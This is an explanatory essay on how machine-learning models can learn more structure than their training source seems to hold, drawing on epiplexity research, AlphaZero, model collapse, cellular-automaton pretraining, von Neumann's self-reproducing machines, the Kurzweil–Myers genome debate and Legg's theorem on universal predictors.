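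At low levels of computation, the direct models gave the shorter total description of model and data. As their computation grew, their predictions improved and their epiplexity rose. Finzi and colleagues think the models were learning to recognise more kinds of glider and more types of collision. Above a certain level of computation, the looped models did better, and the total description and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. This is likely because the looped models had learned the rule itself and could apply it repeatedly. Models with 2, 4 or 8 loops had no advantage over direct prediction, probably because writing the extra rows took more computation than it saved.

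The extra structure therefore substituted for computation that the models lacked or couldn't organise. As in the 48-step experiment, an ordinary program could have run the rule with far less work. Finzi and colleagues expect such a collapse to be uncommon because the brute-force method is infeasible for natural data, where they expect more computation to reveal more structure.

They found another kind of unplanned structure in the Lorenz equations, three short equations whose solutions are chaotic. They had a language model predict the state so far ahead that any rounding error in the starting state would have grown about ten-trillion-fold. Knowing the rounded starting state barely improved the model's predictions. The model still learned roughly how often the system visits each part of its butterfly-shaped region, which is hard to see from the equations.

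### AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will win. A search uses these estimates to look ahead, and it usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. AlphaZero plays against itself in this way, and training adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search chooses and the results of the games. The improved network then guides a better search. DeepMind reported in 2018 that in 1,000 games against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

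The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training program is short too, but the network has tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in those parameters came from. By Kolmogorov complexity, the parameters contain hardly any information if the random choices in training come from a pseudorandom generator with a short seed, because the rules, the training program, the seed and the number of steps are then a short description of the finished network.

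A short program can also play perfect chess. It tries every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. This method, called minimax, would take impossibly long from the opening position, because the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. The best strategy therefore contains little information if computation is unlimited. AlphaZero's parameters are valuable because computation is limited, and they store evaluations of positions that would otherwise require an infeasible search.

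The ceiling argument assumes a fixed source of data, but AlphaZero's games get better as AlphaZero does. It needs no new information about the world, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are best. This works because, unlike in most human activities, a computer can play out any line of moves exactly and the rules determine who has won.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

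Chess also provides a test with human data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict game records from the website Lichess one character at a time. (This is not the group that trained GPT-2 on cellular automata.) The models received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. One saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and the other two saw games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker levels.

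The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, clearly above everyone in their data, but only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable moves. At temperature 1, a model plays each move with the probability it assigns to a human playing it. In the idealised case the paper analyses, its average result is then the average of the players' results, which can't be better than the best player's. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which amounts to a majority vote.

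Suppose the players find the best move in some position 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise spread their mistakes evenly over six other moves. Each mistake then has a probability of 10 per cent. A model that copies these proportions will make a mistake 60 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most popular move will always find the best move. In the experiment, lowering the temperature helped mainly in a small share of positions. For the model with a limit of 1000, it raised the average estimated chance of winning only from 37.8 to about 40 per cent.

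Voting helps only if people make different mistakes, which may be why the model with a rating limit of 1500 did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues found that moves varied less in the datasets with higher limits. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors.

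Choosing the most probable move adds no information to the model's predictions, so the data processing inequality still holds. The choice nevertheless improves the play, which shows that a limit on information does not necessarily limit ability. But the improvement comes from removing errors, and Zhang and colleagues say it is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

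These were small models that learned only by imitation. One review of Yudkowsky's post says the question of what such models could do was academic by 2024, because developers were also using synthetic data and human feedback. Developers now also train language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answers. As with AlphaZero, the correction then comes from something other than human text.

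### Model collapse

The ceiling argument is stronger when a model learns only from another model's output. Suppose one model learns from human text and writes a new collection of text, a second model learns only from that collection, and so on. Each generation processes the text again, so information about the original can only be lost. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this effect model collapse. They found that successive language models became worse at predicting real text, and that rare events disappeared first.

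Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human text, and the first model learns that frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 words to train a second model, the chance that the rare word is missing is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing, a second model that counts words will give it a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can produce it. A larger sample delays the loss but doesn't prevent it, because each generation adds its own sampling errors to those it inherited.

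In Shumailov's experiments, the models deteriorated much less when each round of training kept a tenth of the original human data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that collapse doesn't occur if each new batch is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. They proved this for a simple statistical model and confirmed it in experiments that included small language models.

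In the same example, if every batch has the same size, batch number t makes up only 1/t of the pool when it arrives. Its sampling error therefore adds at most 1/t² as much variance to the word's share of the pool as the first batch's did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total variance stays bounded however many generations follow. This prevents the decline, but it doesn't make the models any better than the human data allow.

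For a model to improve by training on its own outputs, something has to distinguish the good outputs from the bad ones. AlphaZero trains only on its own games and doesn't collapse, because the rules of the game decide every result. A developer who keeps only the generated programs that pass a set of tests also adds a check from outside the model. Without real data or such a check, each generation of models can only copy the previous generation's errors along with its knowledge.

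### Useful structure and unproved gaps

A model that has learned more structure isn't necessarily better at a given task. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final board either before or after the moves. Putting the board first makes prediction harder, because the model has to work out how the game could have led to that position. With enough computation, this format gave higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the models from the two formats were about equally good at chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage in a position.

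*Compositional Objectives* proves a related point about one approximation to epiplexity, though not about epiplexity itself. Under this approximation, two ways of representing the same images can receive identical scores even though one allows perfect classification with a simple method and the other allows only guessing. In the paper's experiments, the image model whose internal representation was easiest to predict was less accurate on most classification tests than one whose representation was much harder to predict.

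Nobody has proved how far a model's structure can exceed that of its source. Finzi and colleagues conjecture that there is no general limit. They think it likely that, for any constant c, some program's output has epiplexity greater than the program's length plus c, even for observers with somewhat more time than the program used. They think so because undoing different programs quickly seems to require different methods, with no single short method that works for all of them.

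Their theorem that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length doesn't show that a model can hold more structure than the source of its data, because the proof uses a secret key that is longer than the structure the theorem guarantees. They also define a form of emergence in which two observers need equally long models to predict one step of a system. To predict many steps, the observer with less computation needs a longer model than the other, and the difference keeps growing as the system grows. The Game of Life looks like an example, but they haven't proved that it is one.

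## What language models learn from data made by simple rules

The structure a model learns from a cellular automaton may be useless for anything else. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on their GPT-2 models, each of which they had trained on a single elementary automaton rule. They could then check whether rules with more complex output produced models that learned other tasks faster. Every rule is eight digits long, so rule length can't explain any difference between the models.

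### One rule for each model

After the first training, Zhang and colleagues froze each model's inner layers, so the weights there no longer changed. For each new task, they trained only a new input layer and a new output layer. The input layer converts the task's symbols into numbers for the inner layers, and the output layer converts the results into an answer. If one model did better than another, the difference had to come from the inner layers, which in each model had been trained on only one automaton.

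In two of the tasks, the model had to predict the next picture in a sequence. In the easy version, squares stay in place and change colour in a fixed order. In the hard one, shapes change colour, rotate and move at the same time. The third task was to predict the next move in chess games between players rated 2200 or higher. The fourth was to find the best move in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps and whoever takes the last object wins.

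Most models eventually solved nearly all the puzzles, so Zhang and colleagues compared how fast the models learned. They defined speed as 1 divided by the number of training rounds a model needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy. For Nim they lowered the mark to 20 per cent, because most models never got past it. They measured output complexity mainly by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the different substrings found when reading through the data.

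| Task | Measure of success | Correlation with output complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | Speed to 80% accuracy | 0.73 |
| Hard puzzle | Speed to 80% accuracy | 0.39 |
| Chess moves | Final accuracy | 0.44 |
| Nim | Speed to 20% accuracy | 0.63 |

All four correlations are statistically significant, but they differ in strength. Complexity accounts for about 54 per cent of the variation on the easy puzzle and only about 15 per cent on the hard one. The p-value for chess, 0.0097, implies a sample of about 34 models.

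On the puzzles, models trained on chaotic (class III) or structured (class IV) rules learned faster on average than models trained on uniform or periodic ones. Models trained on class IV rules did best in chess. But models trained on the chaotic Rules 105, 146 and 150 did poorly on the hard puzzle and in chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance peaks at an intermediate level of complexity, the "edge of chaos", and suggest that some chaotic rules are too random to learn from.

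Randomness is a doubtful explanation for two of the three rules, 150 and 105. Both have exact shortcuts like those of Rule 90, and Rule 105 simply gives every cell the opposite colour to Rule 150. For example, five steps of Rule 150 amount to checking whether an odd number of nine particular cells are black. A programmer can write that in one line, but neural networks often learn odd-or-even rules slowly, because changing any one cell reverses the answer. So these rules may have done badly because they are hard for a network to learn, even though they are easy to compute.

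### More than the eight-digit table

A model needs only the current row and the rule's table to predict the next row. Zhang and colleagues examined whether the models also used earlier rows by measuring attention, the mechanism by which a GPT model weighs the earlier parts of its input. The average attention to the last ten rows had a correlation of 0.66 with the complexity of the data. The model trained on Rule 168, which soon becomes uniform, had low attention to all ten. Rule 179 alternates between two states, and the model trained on it attended to every second row.

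They infer from this that complex data led the models to learn a more complicated solution than the table, and they conjecture that this solution helped with other tasks. Models trained to predict one step ahead did better on those tasks than models trained to predict five, although they had expected one-step prediction to be too easy to teach anything beyond the table.

High attention to earlier rows shows that a model uses them, but not what it computes from them. The model may be using them to infer cells it can't see. The training data were windows 100 cells wide, and if the full row was wider, the outer neighbours of the cells at the window's edges were missing. Earlier rows contain clues about those neighbours. Zhang and colleagues got more convincing evidence by putting the rows in random order before training. The models then learned the easy puzzle much more slowly, and some never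 reached 80 per cent. The patterns within single rows were unchanged, so the benefit must depend on how one row leads to the next.

The paper's boldest conjecture is that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity". The experiment gives this little support. Solving a toy puzzle sooner shows only a narrow kind of intelligence, and predicting a strong player's move is easier than playing well. The new layers also learned from the puzzles and chess games themselves, so the automata were not the models' only training data.

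Longer training may also explain some of the advantage of models trained on complex rules. Training on each automaton stopped once the model no longer improved, and complex data took longer to learn, so these models had usually seen more data. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 67,000 to 708 million parameters, but in that experiment they reported only how fast the models learned the automata, not how well they did afterwards.

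### Why Rule 30 can be learnable and unlearnable

Training on chaotic rules helped on the puzzles, but the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on Rule 30, a chaotic rule, made no progress, probably mainly because they had to predict so many steps ahead. After t steps, a cell's colour depends on up to 2t + 1 cells of the starting row, and the number of possible patterns doubles with each extra cell.

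| Steps ahead | Starting cells that can affect one final cell | Possible patterns of those cells | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | Chaotic rules helped on average (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 4 | 9 | 512 | Networks learned Rule 30 as well as possible (Finzi and colleagues) |
| 5 | 11 | 2,048 | Less useful training than one step (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 8 | 17 | 131,072 | Networks learned Rule 30 as well as possible (Finzi and colleagues) |
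| 48 | All 64 | About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Networks learned nothing from Rule 30 (Finzi and colleagues) |

For the eight-step task, Finzi and colleagues also wrote an explicit program in a language restricted to operations that suit a transformer, the type of network that GPT models use. At 48 steps, a table of all the patterns would be far too large. A network would have to carry out the steps one after another or find a shortcut, and nobody knows a good shortcut for Rule 30. These networks had a fixed number of layers and nowhere to write down intermediate rows, so they could not predict the result of 48 steps, even though Rule 30 itself is easy to learn.

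The prediction distance explains how Zhang's models could learn from chaotic rules at all, but not why learning them helped with puzzles. An eight-entry table gives perfect one-step predictions, so by the strict definition of epiplexity there is very little structure to learn. If the models acquired something more useful than the table, the training method led them to a longer solution than the data required. Training the same networks at each distance and then giving them the same new tasks could test this, but neither group did so.

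Finzi and colleagues point out that class IV rules helped most in Zhang's experiments and that Rule 54, also in class IV, had the highest epiplexity in their own. The agreement is encouraging, but Zhang's results are for 1 or 5 steps, while those of Finzi and colleagues are for 48.

### Random programs as training data

A model trained on a single automaton has only one rule to learn. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, instead used a constantly changing set of random programs. Each program was an LSTM with random weights. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Bloem passed random characters through one LSTM, then fed some of the output into others. A transformer learned to predict the next character in about 20 million of the resulting sequences, each 512 characters long.

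The theoretical case for this method comes from the mathematics of Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose someone picks a program c with probability p(c), and the program then produces the data x with probability p_c(x). Adding up over all the programs gives the overall probability of x:

m(x) = Σ p(c) · p_c(x)

This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms gives, for every program c:

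log₂ 1/m(x) ≤ log₂ 1/p_c(x) + log₂ 1/p(c)

The left side is the number of bits needed to encode x with the mixture of all the programs. The right side is the number needed with program c alone, plus a constant. If program c has a probability of 1/1,024 in the mixture, encoding x with the mixture takes at most 10 extra bits, however long the data are. A model that has learned the mixture well can therefore predict the output of every program in the mixture without being told which program is running.

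The guarantee is weak for complicated sources, because a program with a tiny probability has a large constant. Passing the data through another LSTM brings more complicated programs into the mixture, but it also adds a fixed number of bits to the constant in Bloem's proof. The guarantee also requires that a program in the mixture produced the data. Without some such assumption, the no-free-lunch theorem applies, and no learning method beats any other on average over all possible tasks.

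Before seeing any real text, Bloem's model predicted Wikipedia articles, a German book and computer code much better than chance. It also did better than a Markov model, which counts the characters that have followed each short string so far in the same passage. Larger models did better still, but they failed at some very simple tasks, such as continuing a sequence in which six random binary digits are always followed by the same six in reverse. Bloem concedes that "universal" slightly overstates what the method achieves.

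Bloem then trained the model further on either Wikipedia or the source code of Linux. It ended up about as accurate as a model that had started from random weights, but needed about a million fewer sequences to get there. The first stage used 20 million artificial sequences, so pre-training a model for a single use takes more computation than it saves. The method is worthwhile only if many users share one pre-trained model, or if real data are scarcer than computation.

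### Neural cellular automata before text

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried a similar first stage on much larger language models. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network computes each cell's new state from the states around it. Theirs ran on a grid of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states. A full table of neighbourhoods (a cell and its eight neighbours) would need a billion entries, but the networks they describe have about 600 weights.

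They used a new network with random weights for every sequence and kept only sequences that gzip, a compression program, couldn't shrink to half their size. The language models first learned to predict 164 million tokens of this data. They then trained on ordinary text, code or mathematics, starting with the weights they had learned, except in the layers tied to the vocabulary.

Lee and colleagues report the results as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the model's average loss in bits per token. A perplexity of 14 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table gives their results for models with 1.6 billion parameters. The nested brackets come from an artificial language with 128 kinds of bracket, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one.

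| First stage of training | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Neural cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Natural text | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |

Training on automata data first lowered perplexity by 4 to 6 per cent in these three columns. For web text, the loss fell from about 3.87 to 3.79 bits per token, or roughly 2 per cent. The models also needed fewer tokens to match the final perplexity of a model trained without the first stage. The best speed-up was 1.6 times, even with the automata tokens counted.

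The gain shows no steady trend with model size. On one collection of web text it was 8.6 per cent for a model with 400 million parameters and 5.8 per cent for one with 3 billion. On another it rose from 4 per cent at 1.6 billion parameters to 6 per cent at 3 billion. The longest training run used 98 billion tokens, while developers of leading models use trillions, so it is unclear whether the gain would last at that scale.

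Lee and colleagues were most surprised that automata worked better than text in the first stage. Automata gave a perplexity 5 per cent lower even when the text ran to 1.6 billion tokens, about ten times the amount of automaton data. But this is a weak comparison, because the table shows that a first stage of text makes almost no difference to the result on web text, perhaps because the second stage teaches the same things. Automata therefore seem to teach a model something that a little more text doesn't, but the model still has to learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from text.

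Like AlphaZero's parameters, the automata data have a very low Kolmogorov complexity if all the random choices come from a short seed. They contain no information about language, but they can still improve a language model, because a model with limited computation learns something reusable from them.

### What carries over to text

Lee and colleagues think the reusable part of what a model learns is a method for working out a rule from examples. Every sequence in their data follows a new hidden rule, so a model can't memorise one. It has to infer the rule from the earlier grids and then apply it. In Zhang's experiments, by contrast, a model was trained on the same rule throughout.

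Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network to random weights between the two stages to find where this ability lies. Resetting the attention layers removed the most benefit. They also looked for induction heads, parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it. By their test, networks trained on automata had 22 times as many induction heads as networks with random weights. They cite Zachary Shinnick and colleagues, who trained networks on other artificial data and also found the useful structure mainly in the attention layers.

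The benefit of the first stage depends on how the trained weights are arranged, not just on whether their size is convenient for further training. Lee and colleagues tested this with a model of 400 million parameters. Its perplexity on web text was 17.83 without the first stage and 16.32 with it. When they started from random weights that matched only simple statistics of the weights from the first stage, perplexity was 17.77.

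Improvements on reasoning tests were mostly small, and the models were weak to begin with. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on automata data raised the share of problems a model solved with a single attempt from 3.8 to 4.4 per cent. With 32 attempts at each problem, the share solved at least once rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. Training on nested brackets instead raised it to 37.4 per cent, and the difference between the two results isn't statistically significant.

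On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent with four attempts but fell from 15.4 to 15.0 per cent with one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the models showed no significant gain over those without the first stage. On Mostly Basic Python Programs, another such set, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from about 17 to 21.5 per cent. These results suggest that the first stage makes a model more likely to produce a correct answer within several attempts, but has much less effect on the first attempt.

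### How complex the training data should be

More complex automata weren't always better. Lee and colleagues sorted sequences by how far gzip could compress them and trained separate models on each group. The most complex group, whose sequences kept more than half their original size, worked best for web text, while a group that shrank to between 30 and 40 per cent worked best for code. Their code also compresses further than their web text, to 32 per cent of its original size compared with between 60 and 70 per cent.

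This fits their proposal that artificial data should match the complexity of the target. But the comparison they describe covers only web text and code, which is not enough to establish a general principle. Lee and colleagues say that mathematics also benefits from more complex automata, but that comparison does not include it. The nested brackets in the earlier table are another reason for caution, because they come within 0.01 of the automata on code. A model may therefore gain from practice with matching brackets, whatever the overall complexity of the data.

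The number of cell states also mattered. As the amount of automata data grew, the improvement on text kept growing with two states but levelled off or shrank with 10 or 15, even though the output tends to be more complex with more states. Lee and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of rules may concentrate training on patterns that carry over more reliably. Gzip measures how repetitive the data are, so it would not detect whether their patterns are useful elsewhere.

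### Testing whether a model can infer a rule

*CELLARC* (Lžičar, 2025) is a benchmark that directly tests whether models can infer hidden rules. Each task shows five rows of coloured cells and the row that an unknown automaton produces from each after one to three steps. The model has to predict what the same automaton produces from a sixth row. The automata have two to six colours, and each cell's next colour depends on up to three neighbours on either side. The score is the share of cells that the model colours correctly.

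One set of 1,000 tests resembles the training tasks. A harder set contains only chaotic automata and gives fewer clues to the neighbourhoods in the sixth row.

| Method | Similar tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer with the commonest colour | 50.4% | 28.2% |
| Look up neighbourhoods seen in the examples | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| Transformer with 10 million parameters, trained on such tasks | 58.0% | 32.4% |
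| GPT-5, on 100 tasks from each set | 62.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5, a general language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had no special training for the benchmark. On the same 100 easier tasks, the small transformer scored 61.2 per cent, close to GPT-5's score. On the harder ones it scored 28.1 per cent, far below GPT-5. Lžičar suggests that GPT-5 had already learned about many families of rules from its broad training, so it could recognise one from a few examples. The scores date from 2025 and are weak evidence about the limits of newer models.

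Both output complexity and rule length make these tasks harder. Accuracy fell as the automata became more chaotic, since chaotic rows contain a greater variety of neighbourhoods. A rule with six colours and three neighbours on each side has up to 279,936 entries, and five short examples show only a few dozen of them. No solver could work out the missing entries unless the table had some pattern. About 87 per cent of the rules in the harder tasks are totalistic, which gives them such a pattern. A totalistic rule of that size needs only 36 entries, one for each possible sum of the seven cells.

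## Whether a capable AI needs a complicated design

Language models can pick up useful methods from rules far shorter than themselves. This goes against an old belief that nothing can make something more complicated than itself. Descartes argued in 1641 that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. Machine tools seem to support a similar idea about complexity, since a lathe is more complicated than the screws it cuts. If the belief held for AI, a capable system would need a design at least as complicated as everything it can do.

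### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann discussed this belief in a 1948 lecture and again at the University of Illinois in 1949. He granted that it is plausible for machines. An automaton that builds another one needs a full description of it, plus the equipment to read that description and build from it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. But animals and plants reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods some of their descendants have become more complicated. Von Neumann concluded that automata below some threshold of complication can make only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can make their equals or something more complicated.

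He supported this with a design for a machine that floats among a supply of parts. The machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes, a copier, which duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and a controller. The controller has the constructor build a new machine, has the copier duplicate the tape, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller together, the new machine is identical to the original, including its tape, and can reproduce in the same way.

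Von Neumann used the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of marks to copy. The tape therefore didn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have needed a description of that description, and so on forever. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

D can build a machine with more parts than itself if the tape describes D together with some extra device F, such as a calculator. A D with no calculator will then build a D that has one, along with a tape for making more.

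This doesn't violate the Kolmogorov bound, because the tape counts as input. The parent and its tape take roughly K(D) + K(F) bits to describe, and so do the child and its tape. Von Neumann's design shows how a builder can be simpler than its product, but whoever wrote the tape had to supply the description of F.

Von Neumann suggested that a new F might arise by chance. A random change in the part of the tape that describes D will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change in the part that describes F gives offspring that reproduce with an altered F. Changing one digit on a tape of a million digits adds at most about 20 bits, the number needed to identify the changed digit, so 10,000 such changes can add at most about 200,000 bits. Most changes will be useless or harmful. In nature, the environment removes the harmful ones and so supplies information about what works.

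A machine could also do without chance by counting through every possible tape and building what each one describes. Given enough time and parts, it would build every machine its constructor can make, including some far more complicated than itself. But picking out one result usually takes about as many bits as describing it directly, as with the program that prints every binary string. A long run can, however, add logical depth.

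Von Neumann said he had no exact measure of complication, and the height of his threshold depends on what the machine has to do. He worked out a version as a cellular automaton with 29 states per cell, which needed about 200,000 cells. In 1984 Christopher Langton made a loop of 86 cells, with eight states per cell, that copies itself. The loop can build only more loops, so it shows that a machine can be simple and still reproduce. Building anything that a tape can describe is harder. Producing complex-looking patterns is a separate task, and Wolfram found that a rule of eight binary digits is enough for it.

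### The complexity brake

If a mind's description can come from input, chance or running a program for a long time, nobody has to write it out by hand. In October 2011, *MIT Technology Review* published an exchange about whether people must nevertheless understand a mind before they can build one. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves were replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a "singularity" by 2045, when machines that keep improving would surpass human abilities.

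Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough, because someone also has to write the software. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, lists three ways they considered to get that software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought the first was unlikely by 2045 because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress slows. A computer has billions of identical transistors, but they wrote that evolution and the environment have individually refined every structure and circuit in the brain.

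The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes this passage with approval and thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that new theories sometimes make a subject simpler, as when Newton explained the motions of planets and falling bodies with a few laws. Allen and Greaves did not measure the complexity brake, so their evidence is a general impression of how neuroscience has gone.

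Their argument also depends on the claim that nobody can create the necessary software "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition" (reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*). Lincoln Cannon (2011) denied this within days in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, pointing out that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves's answer to scanning is that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't tell you how to simulate its flight, because you also need to know how the parts work together.

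Developers have since used a method that neither side focused on in 2011. They train networks on text until the networks can write programs and answer questions, though developers still can't explain in detail how the trained networks do it. The complexity brake could still be an accurate description of neuroscience, but these networks are strong evidence against the claim that developers must get past it before they can build a capable AI.

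### How much design fits in a genome

Kurzweil replied to Allen and Greaves in 2011 that the brain can't have a separate design for every circuit, because the genome is too small to hold them all. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits. Doing this for 100 trillion connections would take more than 400 trillion bytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so takes two bits, for a total of 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounds this to 800 million. He says that removing the repetition leaves about 50 million bytes, and he assigns half of that to the brain.

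Kurzweil had been making the argument for years, with varying figures. His Edge essay *One Half an Argument* puts the useful part of the genome at 23 million bytes, while his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* gives a range of 30 to 100 million. In the Edge essay, he explains that so little information is enough because the genome doesn't have to list the connections. It specifies processes that start with random wiring and then organise themselves.

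Kurzweil's compressed figure is too low for the lossless compression he describes. The best specialised software for DNA still needs about 1.6 bits per base pair, which leaves around 600 million bytes. Dropping the DNA that seems to do nothing is a more defensible way to reach his number. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8.2 per cent of the human genome, and 8.2 per cent of 750 million bytes is about 60 million. The half assigned to the brain is only a guess, since many genes serve both the brain and other organs. By any of these figures, the genome is far too short to list the brain's connections.

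The biologist PZ Myers had attacked the argument in August 2010, after press reports that Kurzweil expected people to reverse-engineer the brain within ten years using a million lines of code (25 million bytes at 25 bytes a line). Myers wrote in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome is "not the program; it's the data", and that the program is development, in which cells respond to each other and to their environment. His examples include RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. Its sequence fits in 138 bytes, but understanding what it does requires knowing how it interacts with several other proteins, which biologists learned by experiment rather than from the sequence.

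Kurzweil answered that the press had misreported him. He said that his estimate had been two decades, and that he had cited the genome only to argue against people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code, not as a method of reverse-engineering. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that the two men therefore agreed that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining the brain itself. They still disagreed about whether a short genome shows that the brain's design is simple.

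In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers replied that measuring a seed can't put an upper limit on a process that keeps taking in information. As a comparison, he noted that counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't reveal how much information is in Microsoft Word, and that a perfect emulator of the chip doesn't come with any games.

Myers is right that, under the Kolmogorov bound, everything a developing brain takes in has to be counted along with the genome. The total is the same whether the genome is called program or data, so the dispute is about how much these inputs add. Experience plainly adds a lot, since nobody's genome contains the vocabulary of French. The processor comparison fits experience well, because people write Word and load it from outside the processor.

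It fits the newborn brain less well. Instead of an operating system, an embryo's genome relies on the conditions in the womb, the egg cell with its working machinery, and the laws of chemistry, which are the same for every organism. Nobody has a figure for how much the egg adds, but a cloning experiment gives a hint. In January 2001 a domestic cow gave birth to a gaur, a wild ox, that had grown from a cow's egg with a gaur's nucleus. The calf died of an infection within two days. The differences between a gaur and a cow seem to be mostly in the nucleus, though the egg may well contain a great deal that both species need.

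Myers also objected to Kurzweil's appeal to repetition. Kurzweil had said that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex another module about a billion times. Myers answered that each pyramidal neuron in the cortex is unique, and that a cortex of identical modules wouldn't work. But a short program that makes random choices can produce a billion modules that are all different. The differences count against Kurzweil only if they have to be particular ones, as they would to copy one person's brain with its memories.

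So the genome limits the inherited design that distinguishes a human brain from a liver or a mouse's brain to some tens or hundreds of millions of bytes. It doesn't limit what an adult knows or how long people would need to find a design that short. It also doesn't limit the computation needed to get from the genome to a brain, which takes an embryo months of chemistry in billions of cells. Kurzweil used the figure to make the task look manageable, but Myers's protein example shows why a 138-byte description may take decades of laboratory work to interpret.

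### Insects and Chopin preludes

Kurzweil seems to take the opposite side when arguing against Wolfram. He objected that class IV automata keep producing the same sorts of features however long they run, and never evolve into insects, people or Chopin preludes. When an interviewer from the Argentine newspaper *Clarín* raised this objection in April 2005, Wolfram replied that class IV automata can make surprisingly good music, and that whenever he has thought such systems can't do something, he has turned out to be wrong (*Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, 2005). He expected technology with remarkably simple rules to do remarkably sophisticated things within a few decades.

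This is a weak answer because someone has to decide how black and white cells become notes and which runs are worth hearing, and those decisions are input. Wolfram's surprising results are a reason to be cautious about saying what automata can't do, but they aren't evidence that any automaton will grow an insect.

Kurzweil's objection isn't proved either. Because Rule 110 is universal, it could simulate the evolution of insects from a suitable starting row. The pattern it produces from a simple row might contain the prelude somewhere, but if that pattern is as varied as coin tosses, specifying the prelude's location would take about as many bits as writing out the notes. Searching for the prelude would then be no easier than writing it from scratch.

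His two positions are compatible. Rule 110's design takes eight bits, while the brain's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, so one can believe that a brain's design is small next to its wiring and still think that eight bits are too few. Evolution had more than three billion years to accumulate those 200 million bits through random changes and natural selection.

### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked how short the design of a general learner can be. His result seems at first to show that a capable AI needs a complicated design.

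A predictor, in his sense, is a program that reads the digits of a binary sequence so far and always returns a guess at the next one. It learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. There is no limit on the time or data it may use. The complexity of an infinite sequence ω, written K(ω), is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

Short predictors can learn some extremely complicated sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros, because it makes no mistakes after the tosses end. But for each predictor p there is also a sequence that it gets wrong every time, in which each digit is the opposite of what p guesses from the digits before it. If p starts by guessing 0 and afterwards repeats the previous digit, this sequence is the simple pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

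The program that writes this contrary sequence ω consists of p and a few extra instructions, so

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

for some constant c. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of at most n. It can't learn ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n. Putting the two together gives

K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn all sequences up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. This also holds if the predictor p outputs probabilities, because the contrary program can write whichever digit p assigns the lower probability, and p then does no better than guessing by coin toss.

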